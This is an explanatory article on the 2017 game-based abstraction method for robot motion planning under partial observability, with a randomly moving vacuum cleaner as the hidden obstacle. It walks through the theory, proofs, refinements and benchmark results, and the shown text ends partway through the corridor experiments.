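# Nils Jansen and colleagues on game-based abstraction for robot planning with hidden obstacles

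## Planning around obstacles the robot cannot see: the problem before 2017

Game-based abstraction for robot planning is a method for computing how a robot should move when it cannot always see the moving obstacles around it. It produces a plan and a guaranteed lower bound on the probability that the robot arrives without a collision. Seven researchers published it in 2017: Leonore Winterer, Ralf Wimmer and Bernd Becker at the University of Freiburg, Sebastian Junges and Joost-Pieter Katoen at RWTH Aachen, and Nils Jansen and Ufuk Topcu at the University of Texas at Austin.

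Their standard case is a robot that has to cross a room in which a vacuum cleaner moves at random. The room is a grid in which some cells hold fixed obstacles that neither machine can enter. The two take turns. The robot moves one cell forward or turns 90 degrees on the spot, and the cleaner moves to one of the free neighbouring cells, each with equal probability. The robot's sensors detect the cleaner only within a fixed range (three cells in the experiments, diagonals included) and only when no obstacle lies on the straight line between them. The two collide when they are in the same cell. The robot always has its own position, and the planner has the cleaner's movement probabilities in advance, so only the cleaner's position is uncertain.

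Winterer is the first author of the work and Jansen a co-author. Winterer, Junges and colleagues (2017) presented the conference version, *Motion Planning under Partial Observability using Game-Based Abstraction*, at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control in Melbourne that December. A longer version, *Strategy Synthesis for POMDPs in Robot Planning via Game-Based Abstractions*, followed in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* in 2021. The Aachen group announced the acceptances in *Paper Accepted at CDC 2017* and *Paper in IEEE TAC*. The journal manuscript has a slightly different title, *Strategy Synthesis in POMDPs via Game-Based Abstractions*, and lists Jansen, by then at Radboud University in Nijmegen, as corresponding author.

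### States, observations and the safety demand

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that sees the full state of its world and picks one action at a time. It has a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, and a function P that gives, for each state and each action available in it, the probability of every possible next state. In the vacuum-cleaner case, a state records the robot's cell and heading, the cleaner's cell, and whose turn it is. Winterer, Junges and colleagues (2017) point out in *Abstraction-based Model Checking of POMDPs in Motion Planning* that the number of states grows as n⁴, because each machine can be in roughly n² cells of an n × n grid. A strategy is a rule for picking the agent's next action, which may use the whole history and may choose actions at random.

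A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) adds a finite set of observations and a function λ that assigns one observation to each state. The agent receives λ(s) instead of the state s, and several states may share an observation. For the robot, an observation is its own position plus either the cleaner's cell or a single value meaning "far away". States with the same observation must offer the same actions, because otherwise the agent could tell them apart by checking which actions are available. The agent can only follow an observation-based strategy, which acts the same way after any two histories that look the same to the agent.

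What the planner wants from the strategy is a reach-avoid specification:

P≥p(¬Bad U Goal)

The formula means that, with probability at least p, the agent avoids the bad states, here collisions, until it reaches a goal state. The U stands for "until", which also requires that the agent eventually reach a goal state. A robot that sits in a corner forever may never collide, but it still fails the specification. A strategy that meets the specification is called p-safe.

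### Why the hidden obstacle makes the problem hard

An agent that cannot see the state can still keep track of how likely each state is. This list of probabilities is its belief. Norman, Parker and Zou (2017), in *Verification and control of partially observable probabilistic systems*, give the update rule. After the agent takes action a in belief b and receives observation o, the new belief in a state s′ that matches o is

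b′(s′) = Σₛ P(s, a)(s′) · b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

and every state that does not match o gets probability zero. The numerator adds up all the ways of arriving in s′. The denominator is the total probability of receiving o, so the new numbers again sum to one.

For example, a row has five cells, A to E, and a wall hides all but E from the robot. The robot last saw the cleaner in C, just before the wall blocked its view, and now turns on the spot while the cleaner moves. After one move, the cleaner is in B or D, with probability 1/2 each. After the next, it is in A with probability 1/4, in C with probability 1/2 (which it can reach from B or D), and in E with probability 1/4. If the sensors then detect nothing, the cleaner cannot be in E, and the remaining probabilities sum to 3/4. Dividing by 3/4 gives the new belief that the cleaner is in A with probability 1/3 and in C with probability 2/3.

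If the robot keeps waiting and the cleaner stays out of sight, the probability of A after every second move is 1/3, 2/5, 7/17, 12/29 and so on. It always rises towards √2 − 1 but never reaches it, so even five cells and one hidden machine produce infinitely many beliefs. One can treat these beliefs as the states of a new, fully observable MDP, the belief MDP, whose optimal probabilities equal those of the POMDP. But the standard algorithms for MDPs require a finite set of states, and the belief MDP has infinitely many.

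Planning under partial observability can also require memory. In an MDP, an optimal strategy for a reach-avoid goal can choose each action from the current state alone. Norman and colleagues use a small maze to show why this fails under partial observability. A robot starts in one of eleven locations and detects only the walls next to it, so three corridor cells look identical. Its best plan is to go north to find out which corridor it is in, even though the target lies south of the middle one. If it was in the middle corridor, it then returns to the same cell, gets the same observation, and must this time go south. With this detour, the robot needs 4.3 moves on average, against 3.9 if it could see its location. A little memory is enough in this maze. In general, though, the best action depends on the belief, and because the number of beliefs has no limit, no fixed amount of memory is enough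 for every POMDP.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP and every threshold, whether some strategy reaches the goal with a probability above that threshold. The proof adapts an older result about probabilistic finite automata, machines that read a string of symbols and change state at random. It is undecidable whether any string makes such a machine accept with probability above a threshold. An agent that observes nothing useful faces the same problem, because its plan is just a string of actions. There is also no general algorithm that gets within a guaranteed distance of the best probability. The question becomes decidable with a fixed limit on the number of steps, though answering it still takes a lot of computation, but a robot that may wait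 for a moving obstacle, such as a vacuum cleaner, to get out of its way has no natural limit.

Undecidability means that no algorithm can solve the problem for every POMDP. A method can still compute correct bounds that may not be tight, or work well on a restricted class of models.

### What solvers could do

Probabilistic model checking computes, with guarantees, the probability that a model satisfies a specification. By 2017 it was mature for MDPs, with tools such as PRISM and Storm. The main tool for POMDPs was an extension of PRISM, often called PRISM-pomdp. Norman, Parker and Zou first presented its method in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (2015), then at full length in their 2017 article.

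PRISM-pomdp lays a grid over the space of beliefs. At resolution M, the grid contains the beliefs in which every probability is a multiple of 1/M. The tool computes values at these points and interpolates between them to get an upper bound on the best achievable probability. It then builds a strategy from the actions that looked best in this calculation and applies it to the POMDP. No choices remain, so the tool can compute the strategy's success probability exactly, which gives a lower bound on the optimum. If the two bounds are too far apart, the user can raise M. The user cannot know in advance how large the gap will be, and a finer grid sometimes widens it.

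Norman and colleagues computed bounds on the smallest expected number of steps to the target in a 14-state version of the maze. At M = 2, they needed only 34 grid points. The lower bound was 4.38, but the upper bound was infinite because the strategy they obtained was not certain to reach the target. At M = 3, the bounds were 4.87 and 5.31, and at M = 6, with 501 grid points, both were 5.3077. Their largest models had close to 60,000 states.

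Size alone is a poor guide to difficulty, however. Norman and colleagues also modelled a protocol in which six diners try to learn whether one of them paid the bill without learning who. The tool bounded one diner's chance of guessing the payer between 0.2 and 1.0, and the upper bound is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. They suspect the cause is the large number of states that share a single observation, along with their basic approximation method. If they are right, the same problem could affect the vacuum-cleaner case, where a bigger room has more cells in which an unseen cleaner could be. Later tools have refined the approach. According to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024), Storm lets the grid resolution vary between observations and computes the two bounds independently.

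Researchers in AI planning had their own programs, called point-based solvers, which save work by computing values only for a sample of beliefs. Most of them maximise discounted reward, in which a reward that arrives after t steps is multiplied by βᵗ, with β a little below one. Discounted reward suits many tasks, but it does not measure the probability of reaching the goal safely. Suppose the reward at the goal is 1 and β is 0.95. A route that is certain to arrive after 100 steps has a value of about 0.006. A shortcut that takes 10 steps but ends in a collision four times out of ten has a value of about 0.36, so the solver chooses the shortcut. In the journal manuscript, Winterer and colleagues name pomdp-solve and DESPOT as solvers with this limitation. They found one, SolvePOMDP, that allows β = 1. If the only reward is a 1 for entering the goal, and the run effectively ends at a goal or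 a collision, the maximum undiscounted reward equals the maximum reach-avoid probability.

Abstraction, which replaces a model with a smaller one that still yields valid conclusions, had also been applied to POMDPs. In January 2017 Zhang, Wu and Lin presented what they called the first such result in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs*. Their method starts from a very coarse model and splits it wherever an apparent violation does not exist in the original. It covers safety properties over a fixed number of steps, which keeps the problem decidable and lets them prove that the procedure always reaches an answer. Winterer and colleagues objected that the method had no available implementation and no analysis of how it scales.

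### Games, and abstraction by games

The method also draws on probabilistic two-player games, which come from work on fully observable models. Such a game is an MDP in which some states belong to the agent, Player 1, and the rest to an adversary, Player 2. The player who owns the current state picks the action, and chance determines the next state. The game satisfies a reach-avoid specification if Player 1 has a strategy that reaches the goal while avoiding bad states with probability at least p against every strategy of Player 2.

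Such games are much easier to handle than POMDPs because both players see the state. Winterer and colleagues cite 1992 work on stochastic games by Anne Condon, a co-author of the undecidability proof, for the fact that memoryless deterministic strategies suffice. This means that player 1 can do as well as possible with a table that lists one action per state. Intuitively, the past doesn't affect what either player can still achieve from a state they both see. Choosing actions at random doesn't help either, since a random mix of actions is worth an average of their values, which never exceeds the best of them.

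The computation is simple and does not use beliefs. Value iteration starts with value 1 at the goal states and 0 everywhere else, with the bad states fixed at 0. Each round sets an action's value to the probability-weighted average of its next states' values. A state's value is then the maximum over its actions if Player 1 moves there, or the minimum if Player 2 does. The values converge to the highest probability of reaching a goal state while avoiding bad states that Player 1 can guarantee. PRISM-games, a version of PRISM for such games, had been available since 2013.

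Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006), in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, used these games to shrink large MDPs. They divide the states into blocks and treat each block as one abstract state. This loses information, because the same action may have different outcomes in different states of a block. They therefore add a second player, who chooses which state of the block is the real one. The probability of then moving to a given block is the sum of the probabilities of moving to each state in it.

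Using two players separates the choices already in the MDP from those introduced by merging states. If a single player made both, the analysis would return only one interval. For an MDP in which the worst strategy almost never reaches the target and the best almost always does, that interval would be nearly 0 to 1, and nobody could tell whether the abstraction was bad or the strategies really differed that much. With separate players, the analysis gives a lower and an upper bound for the minimum probability, and another pair for the maximum. The gap within each pair measures how much precision is lost by merging. In 2006 the user had to supply the blocks. Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010), in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, added methods that use this gap to refine the blocks automatically.

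The order of moves matters. In the 2006 and 2010 papers, the real state is chosen first and the action second. In the construction Winterer and colleagues describe, the agent commits to an action first, and then the adversary picks the worst state of the block for that action. Consider a block with two states, s and t. Action a leads to the goal with probability 0.9 from s and 0.6 from t, while action b does so with probability 0.5 from s and 0.8 from t. If the adversary moves first, the agent answers s with a and t with b, and reaches the goal with probability at least 0.8. This lower bound is correct for an agent that sees the state, but not for one that cannot tell s from t and so has to choose between a and b without knowing which state it is in. If the agent moves first, a guarantees 0.6 and b guarantees 0.5, so the value of the game is 0.6, which the agent can achieve in either state.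 This second order is the one that suits a robot with a hidden obstacle, and in 2017 Winterer and colleagues let the robot's observations determine the blocks.

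## How the 2017 method turns a POMDP into a game

The construction starts from a map of how each object can move, combines the maps into a POMDP, and merges the states that look the same to the robot. Winterer and colleagues illustrate it with a toy world small enough to check by hand, with three locations, one robot and one moving obstacle. On each turn the robot must move to one of the other two locations, while the obstacle moves at random. From location 1 the obstacle goes to 2 or 3 with equal probability, from 2 it always goes to 3, and from 3 it usually goes to 1 but sometimes stays. The robot detects the obstacle only when they share a location, which means they have already collided.

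### From maps to a POMDP

Each object has a world graph, whose nodes are the positions the object can take and whose edges are its possible movements. A position can include more than a location, such as the direction an object faces, so the robot in the vacuum-cleaner case has four positions in every cell. Every position must have at least one available movement, so that no object gets stuck. The robot also has a view function, which gives the locations it can see from each position. Each obstacle has a fixed random strategy that assigns a probability to every available movement. These probabilities may depend on the positions of both the obstacle and the robot, so the model could include a cleaner that tends to move towards the robot.

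The world MDP combines these graphs. For the toy world, it has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 states, one for each combination of positions and turn. When the robot acts, its position changes and the turn passes to the obstacle. On the obstacle's turn, the only action is a placeholder, and the obstacle's strategy determines the probabilities of the next states.

The world POMDP adds observations, in which "far away" stands for any obstacle out of view, even one just behind a wall. If the robot is in location 3 of the toy world, it observes (3, far away) whether the obstacle is in location 1 or 2.

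The definitions assume that the robot's own position, the obstacles' movement probabilities and the goal locations are known. They also assume that the sensors detect every obstacle in view and never report a wrong position, and that all objects take turns in a fixed order.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. The robot's movements can have random outcomes, for example because its wheels slip, and there can be several obstacles. If the planner has no probabilities for an obstacle's movements, Winterer and colleagues suggest giving those choices to the adversary as well. The method also extends to a team of robots if they share all their information. A sensor that sometimes misses a visible obstacle is harder to include because it does not directly fit the definitions, which give each state exactly one observation.

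### The abstract game

In the game, each observation becomes one Player 1 state. This state is a block B that contains all POMDP states with the same observation and the same object to move. Player 1 picks an action α, which leads to a Player 2 state ⟨B, α⟩. There the adversary picks a state s from the block, and chance determines the next block B′ with probability

P′(⟨B, α⟩, s)(B′) = Σ P(s, α)(s′), summed over all states s′ in B′

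While the single obstacle is in view, the block contains only one state, so the adversary has nothing to choose and the obstacle moves with its normal probabilities. Once the obstacle is hidden, the adversary chooses its location, but the obstacle still moves from there with its normal probabilities. Suppose the robot is in location 3 of the toy world and the hidden obstacle is about to move. The adversary places the obstacle in location 2, from which it is certain to hit the robot, rather than in location 1, from which it would hit the robot with probability 1/2.

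The game contains no beliefs. For each robot position, all the beliefs the robot could have while the cleaner is out of sight correspond to a single Player 1 state, which also keeps the game small. With a viewing range of three cells, the robot sees at most a 7 × 7 square, so the game has at most 49 visible cleaner positions and one "far away" for each robot position. In a 50 × 50 room without fixed obstacles, the world MDP has 2,500 cleaner positions for each robot position. The researchers' software generates the game directly from the grid, which saves the work of building the POMDP first.

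The game's states are observations, so the robot can use Player 1's table of actions unchanged. It looks up its current observation and takes the action listed there.

Winterer, Junges and colleagues give the intuition behind the merging in *Abstraktions-basierte Verifikation von POMDPs im Motion-Planning Kontext*, a short German summary of the work. As long as an obstacle is out of view, its exact position has little influence on which action is best. This is plausible for a robot with a wide view in an open room, where a hidden obstacle is several moves away, but it fails when the obstacle may be right around the corner.

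### One move, worked through

The toy world is an extreme case of this failure. Suppose the robot is in location 3 and has to move to 1 or 2. It can't see the obstacle, but believes the obstacle is in 1 with probability, say, 0.9 and in 2 with probability 0.1. Only the safety of this one move matters.

| Robot moves to | Obstacle in 1 | Obstacle in 2 | Probability of a safe move in the POMDP | Value in the game |
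|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | collision | safe | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | safe | collision | 0.9 | 0 |

In the POMDP, the robot should move to 2, which is safe with probability 0.9. In the game, the adversary chooses the obstacle's location after seeing the robot's move. It places the obstacle in whichever of 1 and 2 the robot chose, so the value of the game is 0. Tossing a coin does not help the robot, because the adversary sees the result before choosing.

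Both moves have the same value in the game, so a solver may return either the strategy that is safe with probability 0.9 in the POMDP or the one that is safe with probability 0.1.

If the robot remembers something that rules out location 2, the adversary has to place the obstacle in location 1. The robot then moves to location 2, and the value of the game is 1.

In their conference paper, Winterer and colleagues list two ways in which the abstraction makes a hidden obstacle more dangerous than it really is. First, the adversary may choose freely where the POMDP has probabilities, so an unlikely location counts as much as a likely one, as in the table. Second, a hidden obstacle can jump. In the row of cells A to E, where the robot can see only E, the adversary may place the cleaner in A on one turn and in D on the next, although the real cleaner moves one cell at a time. From D, it enters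 E with probability 1/2. The researchers call such jumps spurious movements. In his lecture slides *Planning under Partial Observability*, Jansen (2019) explains the same effect with a dust storm that can jump while the robot is too far away to see it.

### Why the guarantee carries over

A strategy's safety probability can be far lower in the game than in the POMDP, but it is never higher. Theorem 1 states that if a Player 1 strategy is p-safe in the game, then a robot that follows it in the POMDP is p′-safe for some p′ ≥ p.

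The proof rests on one particular adversary, which chooses hidden states at random with exactly the probabilities in the robot's belief. Suppose the robot has belief b, its current observation corresponds to block B, and its strategy prescribes action α. The belief gives positive probability only to states in B, so the adversary can pick each state s in B with probability b(s). The game then moves to block B′ with probability

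Σ b(s) · P(s, α)(s′), summed over all s in B and all s′ in B′

This is also the probability that the robot in the POMDP receives the observation belonging to B′, which is the denominator Pr(o | a, b) of the belief update. The adversary sees every observation and action, so it can update the belief after each step and choose in the same way again. Both models start from the same observation. By induction on the number of steps, every finite sequence of observations and actions therefore has the same probability in both.

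Against this adversary, the robot's probability of reaching the goal without a collision is therefore p′, the same as in the POMDP. The strategy guarantees a probability of at least p against every adversary, including this one, so p′ ≥ p.

The argument works only if collisions and goals are visible in the observations. Otherwise two runs with the same observations could differ in whether the robot had crashed, and equal probabilities for the observations would prove nothing about safety. Under the method's assumptions, the robot always sees its own location and any obstacle there, and whether it has reached the goal depends only on that location. The argument would fail for a requirement such as "never come within five cells of the cleaner" if the robot could see only three cells.

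The other requirement concerns the adversary's memory. Winterer and colleagues define p-safety in the game against memoryless, deterministic adversaries, which always pick the same state in the same situation, while the adversary in the proof uses both randomness and the whole history. A guarantee against the simpler adversaries still covers all of them. Once the robot's strategy is fixed, only the adversary has choices left, so the game becomes an ordinary finite MDP. In such an MDP, an adversary with memory and randomness cannot make the probability of reaching the goal safely any lower than the best memoryless, deterministic adversary can.

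The conference paper gives only an informal argument for the theorem. In the journal manuscript, Winterer and colleagues prove it by matching each transition of the POMDP with two transitions of the game, the robot's action and the adversary's choice. They state that some adversary reproduces the POMDP, but they do not write out that adversary's probabilities, which come from the belief. Kattenbelt and colleagues used a similar technique for MDPs in 2010. In their proof, players who choose according to conditional probabilities make a coarse game behave exactly like a finer one.

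Once the planner has a strategy from the game, a model checker can compute its true safety probability in the POMDP, just as PRISM-pomdp does for its own strategies. This step is called lifting. The researchers write the result as p + τ, where τ is the amount by which the game underestimated the strategy. The best strategy for the POMDP may be better still, because the game selects its strategy for the worst case. To get an upper bound u, they solve the world MDP as though the robot could see everything. The four numbers always satisfy

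p ≤ p + τ ≤ optimum ≤ u

For the worked move, p is 0 and u is 1. Lifting gives 0.9 or 0.1, depending on how the solver broke the tie.

### Why the blocks cannot be split freely

If the guaranteed probability is too low, the obvious remedy is a finer abstraction. This is straightforward for MDPs. Kattenbelt and colleagues prove that splitting blocks further never makes the bounds worse, and the bounds are exact when each block contains one state.

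For POMDPs, the same step can produce a false guarantee. Suppose the planner splits the block (3, far away) into one Player 1 state with the obstacle in 1 and another with the obstacle in 2. Player 1 can now move to 2 in the first state and to 1 in the second, so the game has value 1. The real robot receives the same observation in both cases, so it cannot follow this strategy, and its best probability is still 0.9. Hiding the difference from Player 1 would create a partially observable game, which is no easier to solve than the POMDP.

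The game may therefore separate two situations only if the robot can tell them apart. The robot's current observation is the same in both, but its earlier observations may differ. Winterer and colleagues use these earlier observations in three history-based refinements, which differ in how much the robot remembers.

### Letting the robot remember

Suppose the robot moves behind a wall and loses sight of the cleaner, which is still where the robot last saw it. In the basic game, the adversary may now put the cleaner in any hidden cell. The one-step refinement adds Player 1 states that record the exact position of a cleaner that has just dropped out of view. The game can enter these states only from states in which the cleaner was visible, and the record lasts for one step.

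Winterer and colleagues also treat the obstacle's position as unambiguous when the obstacle itself moves out of view. This is correct in the toy world, where an obstacle that leaves location 3 can only be in 1, but not always in a grid. A cleaner in a corner of the robot's square field of view can leave through either of two sides, and the robot cannot tell which. To keep the guarantee, the game has to treat both possible cells as one Player 1 state and let the adversary choose between them.

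The robot can also store where it last saw the obstacle and the number m of moves the obstacle has made since. The adversary may then place the obstacle only within m moves of that position. The count can stop at the diameter of the graph, the most moves needed to get from any position to another, because by then the obstacle could be anywhere.

This removes many spurious movements, but not all. If the cleaner was last in cell C of the five-cell row and has moved twice without appearing in E, it must be in A or C, but the rule also permits B and D, which are only one move from C. The extra memory can also make the game much larger. An empty 10 × 10 grid has 100 possible last positions and a diameter of 18, so a single "far away" could become as many as 1,800 different values for each robot position.

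A version that needs less computation divides the room into regions and stores, for each one, only whether the obstacle could be there. Each time the obstacle moves, the regions next to any that could have contained it are marked as possible too. With four regions, there are at most 16 combinations. If every region is a single position, this version is the same as the multi-step refinement. Regions work especially well when the only connection between two of them runs through the area the robot can see, because the robot then notices if the obstacle crosses. In a narrow corridor, for example, a robot that has passed the cleaner can rule out meeting it again further ahead. The basic game allows a new encounter at any point, and the resulting loss of safety grows with the length of the corridor.

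Theorem 2 extends the guarantee to all three refinements, so a p-safe strategy in the refined game corresponds to a p-safe strategy in the POMDP. Adding the robot's record to every state of the POMDP gives the robot no new information, because it can work out the record from its own observations. The refined game is an abstraction of this larger POMDP. The adversary from the proof of Theorem 1 is still allowed, because the refinements exclude only positions that the obstacle cannot have reached, and these have probability zero in the belief. The rest of the proof is unchanged. The robot now has to keep the record while it moves, so its strategy needs a finite amount of memory.

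According to Theorem 3, if the basic game has a p-safe strategy, the refined game has a p′-safe one with p′ ≥ p. More memory therefore never lowers the guarantee, though it may not raise it. This is because Player 1 can ignore the record and play the old strategy, while the adversary has only some of its earlier options.

### When the method finds no safe strategy

The refinements restrict where the adversary can place the obstacle, but the adversary can still ignore the probabilities. If the obstacle in the worked move really could be in either location, the game still has value 0, no matter how much the robot remembers. Splitting blocks eventually gives the exact answer for MDPs, but remembering more observations isn't guaranteed to do so here.

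The method is therefore sound but incomplete, meaning that any guarantee it produces is correct, but a p-safe strategy may exist even if the method fails to find one. Winterer and colleagues attribute the incompleteness to the undecidability of the general problem, but in the worked move the cause is more immediate. The optimum of 0.9 is trivial to compute, but the game does not reach it because the adversary can pick the less likely location. Only the upper bound u can show that a demand is impossible, because if u is below p, even a robot that sees everything would fail. When p lies between the lifted probability and u, the planner still cannot tell whether a p-safe strategy exists.

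The remaining option is to change the room by adding a camera. A camera makes certain cells visible wherever the robot is, which adds observations to the POMDP and leaves the adversary fewer choices. The highest achievable safety probability cannot fall in either the POMDP or the game, since the robot can ignore the camera. In the conference paper, Winterer and colleagues suggest placing cameras where the analysis shows collisions occurring. Unlike the history-based refinements, a camera changes the problem as well as the abstraction, so the new guarantee holds only while the camera is in place and working.

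## What the experiments of 2017 to 2021 show about scale and safety

Winterer and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids, always with a single vacuum cleaner and a viewing range of three cells. The robot starts in the upper-left corner and has to reach the lower-right corner, where the cleaner starts. They used five kinds of grid: open rooms, rooms with a cross-shaped obstacle in the middle, a 25 × 25 room with up to 70 randomly placed obstacles, two rooms with a doorway between them, and corridors four cells wide.

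For each grid, a Python program writes the game for PRISM-games and the original POMDP for PRISM-pomdp. The game always includes the one-step refinement, so the robot briefly remembers where the cleaner went out of view even in the results without further refinement. The researchers ran everything on a desktop computer and stopped any run that used more than 5,400 seconds of processor time or 10 GB of memory.

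In 2017 their software could not yet lift a strategy to the POMDP, so the conference paper contains only the guarantees from the game. For the journal version they added lifting, a comparison with SolvePOMDP, and five random obstacle layouts. The journal figures below come from the arXiv manuscript, not the typeset article.

### Open rooms

The open rooms allow the most direct comparison because both tools ran on the same grids. The times cover solving the model but not building it. The upper bound is the best safety probability for a robot that always sees the cleaner.

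| Room | POMDP states | PRISM-pomdp | Game states | Guarantee from the game | Lifted | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 299 | 0.8323 (0.26 s) | 396 | 0.8323 (0.04 s) | 0.8323 | 0.8323 |
| 4 × 4 | 983 | 0.9556 (1.8 s) | 1,344 | 0.9556 (0.08 s) | 0.9556 | 0.9556 |
| 5 × 5 | 2,835 | 0.9882 (176 s) | 6,016 | 0.9740 (0.5 s) | 0.9825 | 0.9882 |
| 5 × 6 | 4,390 | 0.9945 (4,215 s) | 7,986 | 0.9785 (0.5 s) | 0.9893 | 0.9945 |
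| 6 × 6 | 6,705 | out of memory | 10,544 | 0.9830 (1.4 s) | 0.9933 | 0.9970 |
| 8 × 8 | 24,893 | out of memory | 23,128 | 0.9897 (6.3 s) | 0.9992 | 0.9998 |
| 10 × 10 | 66,297 | out of memory | 40,464 | 0.9914 (13 s) | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 20 × 20 | – | timed out | 199,144 | 0.9921 (127 s) | 0.9999 | 0.9999 |
| 30 × 30 | – | timed out | 477,824 | 0.9921 (489 s) | out of memory | 0.9999 |
| 40 × 40 | – | timed out | 876,504 | 0.9921 (1,726 s) | out of memory | 0.9999 |
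| 50 × 50 | – | timed out | 1,395,184 | 0.9921 (3,963 s) | out of memory | out of memory |

The largest room PRISM-pomdp could solve was 5 × 6, which took it 70 minutes. The game-based abstraction took half a second but produced a worse strategy, which fails about once in 93 runs, compared with about once in 180 for the best strategy. The method guarantees only that its strategy fails no more often than about once in 47 runs.

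In larger rooms the strategy becomes safer, but its guarantee hardly improves. At 10 × 10 and 20 × 20, the lifted probability equals the upper bound to four decimal places, so no other strategy could be noticeably safer. The guarantee stays at 0.9921, which allows dozens of times more failures than actually occur. Winterer and colleagues also computed that a robot that ignores the cleaner arrives safely with probability 0.2429 in the 3 × 3 room and 0.8209 in the 10 × 10 room. Small rooms are more dangerous for any strategy because the robot has less space to get out of the way and is more often trapped in a corner or against a wall.

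PRISM-pomdp produced results only in the smallest rooms, where partial observability makes almost no difference to the optimum. In a 4 × 4 room, no cell is more than three rows or columns from any other and nothing blocks the view, so the robot always sees the cleaner. The POMDP is therefore really an MDP, and all the probabilities agree. In the 5 × 5 and 5 × 6 rooms the cleaner can be out of range, but PRISM-pomdp's result still equals the upper bound, so not seeing the cleaner barely lowers the probability that the best strategy achieves.

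The comparison with SolvePOMDP has the same weakness. SolvePOMDP took 68 seconds and 107 iterations to confirm PRISM-pomdp's result for the 3 × 3 room, and it timed out on the 4 × 4 room after nine iterations. An ordinary MDP algorithm would solve both rooms almost at once, so the time-out reflects the limits of SolvePOMDP much more than the difficulty of planning around hidden obstacles.

*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023) compared both competitors with SARSOP, a point-based solver from 2008, on other benchmarks. PRISM-pomdp ran out of memory every time, and SolvePOMDP ran out of time on all but the smallest models. SARSOP handled much larger models but also failed on those with tens of thousands of states and observations. Winterer and colleagues had ruled out most solvers of this kind because, like SARSOP, they maximise discounted reward. They could still have run one and computed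 the true safety probability of its strategy, as they did for their own. Without such a test, it is hard to tell how far ahead of the best available solvers their method was.

### Why the game reaches larger rooms

In rooms up to 6 × 6, the game has more states than the POMDP, partly because it needs extra states for the adversary's choices. PRISM-pomdp fails on these rooms because it has to handle beliefs (probability distributions over the POMDP's states), which the game does not use.

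The size of the belief grid that Norman and colleagues use gives an idea of how much computation the tool needs. At resolution M, the grid has one point for every way of dividing M equal shares of probability among the cells where the cleaner could be. A robot in the corner of a 5 × 6 room sees 16 of the 30 cells, leaving 14 where the cleaner could be. At M = 6, this one robot position needs 27,132 grid points. The number rises to 177,100 in a 6 × 6 room and about 580 million in a 10 × 10 room. Winterer and colleagues do not report which resolution they used, but at any resolution above 1 the number of points grows much faster than the room. The game replaces all these points with a single "far away" state, plus the few extra states of the one-step refinement.

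The number of states also matters in larger rooms. In an n × n room, the number of states grows as n⁴ for the POMDP and as r²n² for the game, where r is the viewing range, because the game lists the cleaner's exact position only near the robot. With r fixed, doubling the sides of a large room multiplies the POMDP's states by about 16 and the game's by about 4. In the experiments, the game's states increased by a factor of 4.4 from 20 × 20 to 40 × 40.

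The game grows with r², so a longer-range sensor makes it larger. A robot that sees six cells in every direction has up to 169 cells in view, compared with 49 for a robot that sees three, so the game becomes about three times as large while the POMDP keeps the same number of states. The reduction in size is greatest for a robot with a short sensor range in a large room, but the adversary also has the most freedom there.

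Game-based abstraction also has a limit, because solving time rises faster than the number of states. When the room grows from 40 × 40 to 50 × 50, the game grows by 59 percent and the solving time more than doubles. Building and solving the 50 × 50 game took about 4,300 of the 5,400 seconds allowed, so a 60 × 60 room would probably have timed out.

### Is it three orders of magnitude?

In the conclusion of the manuscript, Winterer and colleagues claim that their method handles state spaces "up to three orders of magnitude" (about 1,000 times) larger than general-purpose POMDP solvers can. They write "several orders-of-magnitude larger" in the abstract of the journal article, which appears on the University of Freiburg's *Leonore Winterer* page. Whether the results for the open rooms support these claims depends on what one counts.

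| What one counts | Largest room for PRISM-pomdp (5 × 6) | Largest room for the game (50 × 50) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid cells | 30 | 2,500 | about 80 |
| States of the model that the tool solved | 4,390 | 1,395,184 | about 320 |
| States of the POMDP | 4,390 | 30 to 41 million (estimate) | about 7,000 to 9,400 (estimate) |

The last row is an extrapolation, because the researchers never built the POMDP for the 50 × 50 room. If the number of states grows as n⁴, scaling up from the 5 × 6 room gives about 30 million, and from the 10 × 10 room about 41 million.

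The claim is too strong for the first two rows and too modest for the third. Jansen and colleagues probably mean the third, since they add that the game needs fewer states for the same grid. Extrapolating from the 10 × 10 room in the same way gives a 30 × 30 POMDP about 1,200 times the size of the 5 × 6 one. The 30 × 30 room is the largest they describe as taking only minutes, so the figure may come from it. In the introduction they write more loosely of an "improvement" of up to three orders of magnitude. If that includes speed, the 5 × 6 room easily supports it, because the game was solved nearly 8,000 times faster.

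All these ratios use the largest instance of this task that PRISM-pomdp solved. On other tasks, Norman and colleagues analysed models with close to 60,000 states. The 50 × 50 game is only about 23 times larger than that, and the estimated POMDP is about 500 to 700 times larger. The claim is therefore reasonable for these grids if one counts the states of the original problem, but the experiments do not establish it for POMDP solvers in general.

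PRISM-pomdp bounds the highest achievable safety probability from both sides, while the game gives only a lower bound. The lower bound is enough if the planner requires a safety probability of 0.99 in the 50 × 50 room, because the game guarantees 0.9921. If the requirement is 0.995, the experiments don't show whether it can be met. The strategy from the game may well meet it, but lifting ran out of memory, and so did the computation of the upper bound.

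Lifting reaches its limit before the game does because it needs the POMDP, which the game was meant to avoid. Better software might raise this limit. Fixing the strategy leaves the POMDP with only one action in each state, so it should take less memory than the fully observable MDP of the same room. Yet lifting failed at 30 × 30, while the researchers could still solve the MDP at 40 × 40. They could also have estimated the strategy's safety by simulating many runs, which does not require building the whole model, but they report no such estimate.

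### Where the guarantee is loose

In an open room, the guarantee is pessimistic but above 0.97 for rooms of 5 × 5 or larger. The guarantee is much worse in a long corridor, at a doorway or among many obstacles.

In the corridors, the robot has to pass the cleaner to get from one end to the other. The guarantee falls from 0.9228 for a 4 × 40 corridor to 0.8923, 0.8628 and 0.8343 for lengths of 60, 80 and 100. Each additional 20 cells of length multiplies it by about 0.967, which would be expected because the basic game allows repeated encounters. If this continued, the guarantee for a corridor 400 cells long would be about 0.5.

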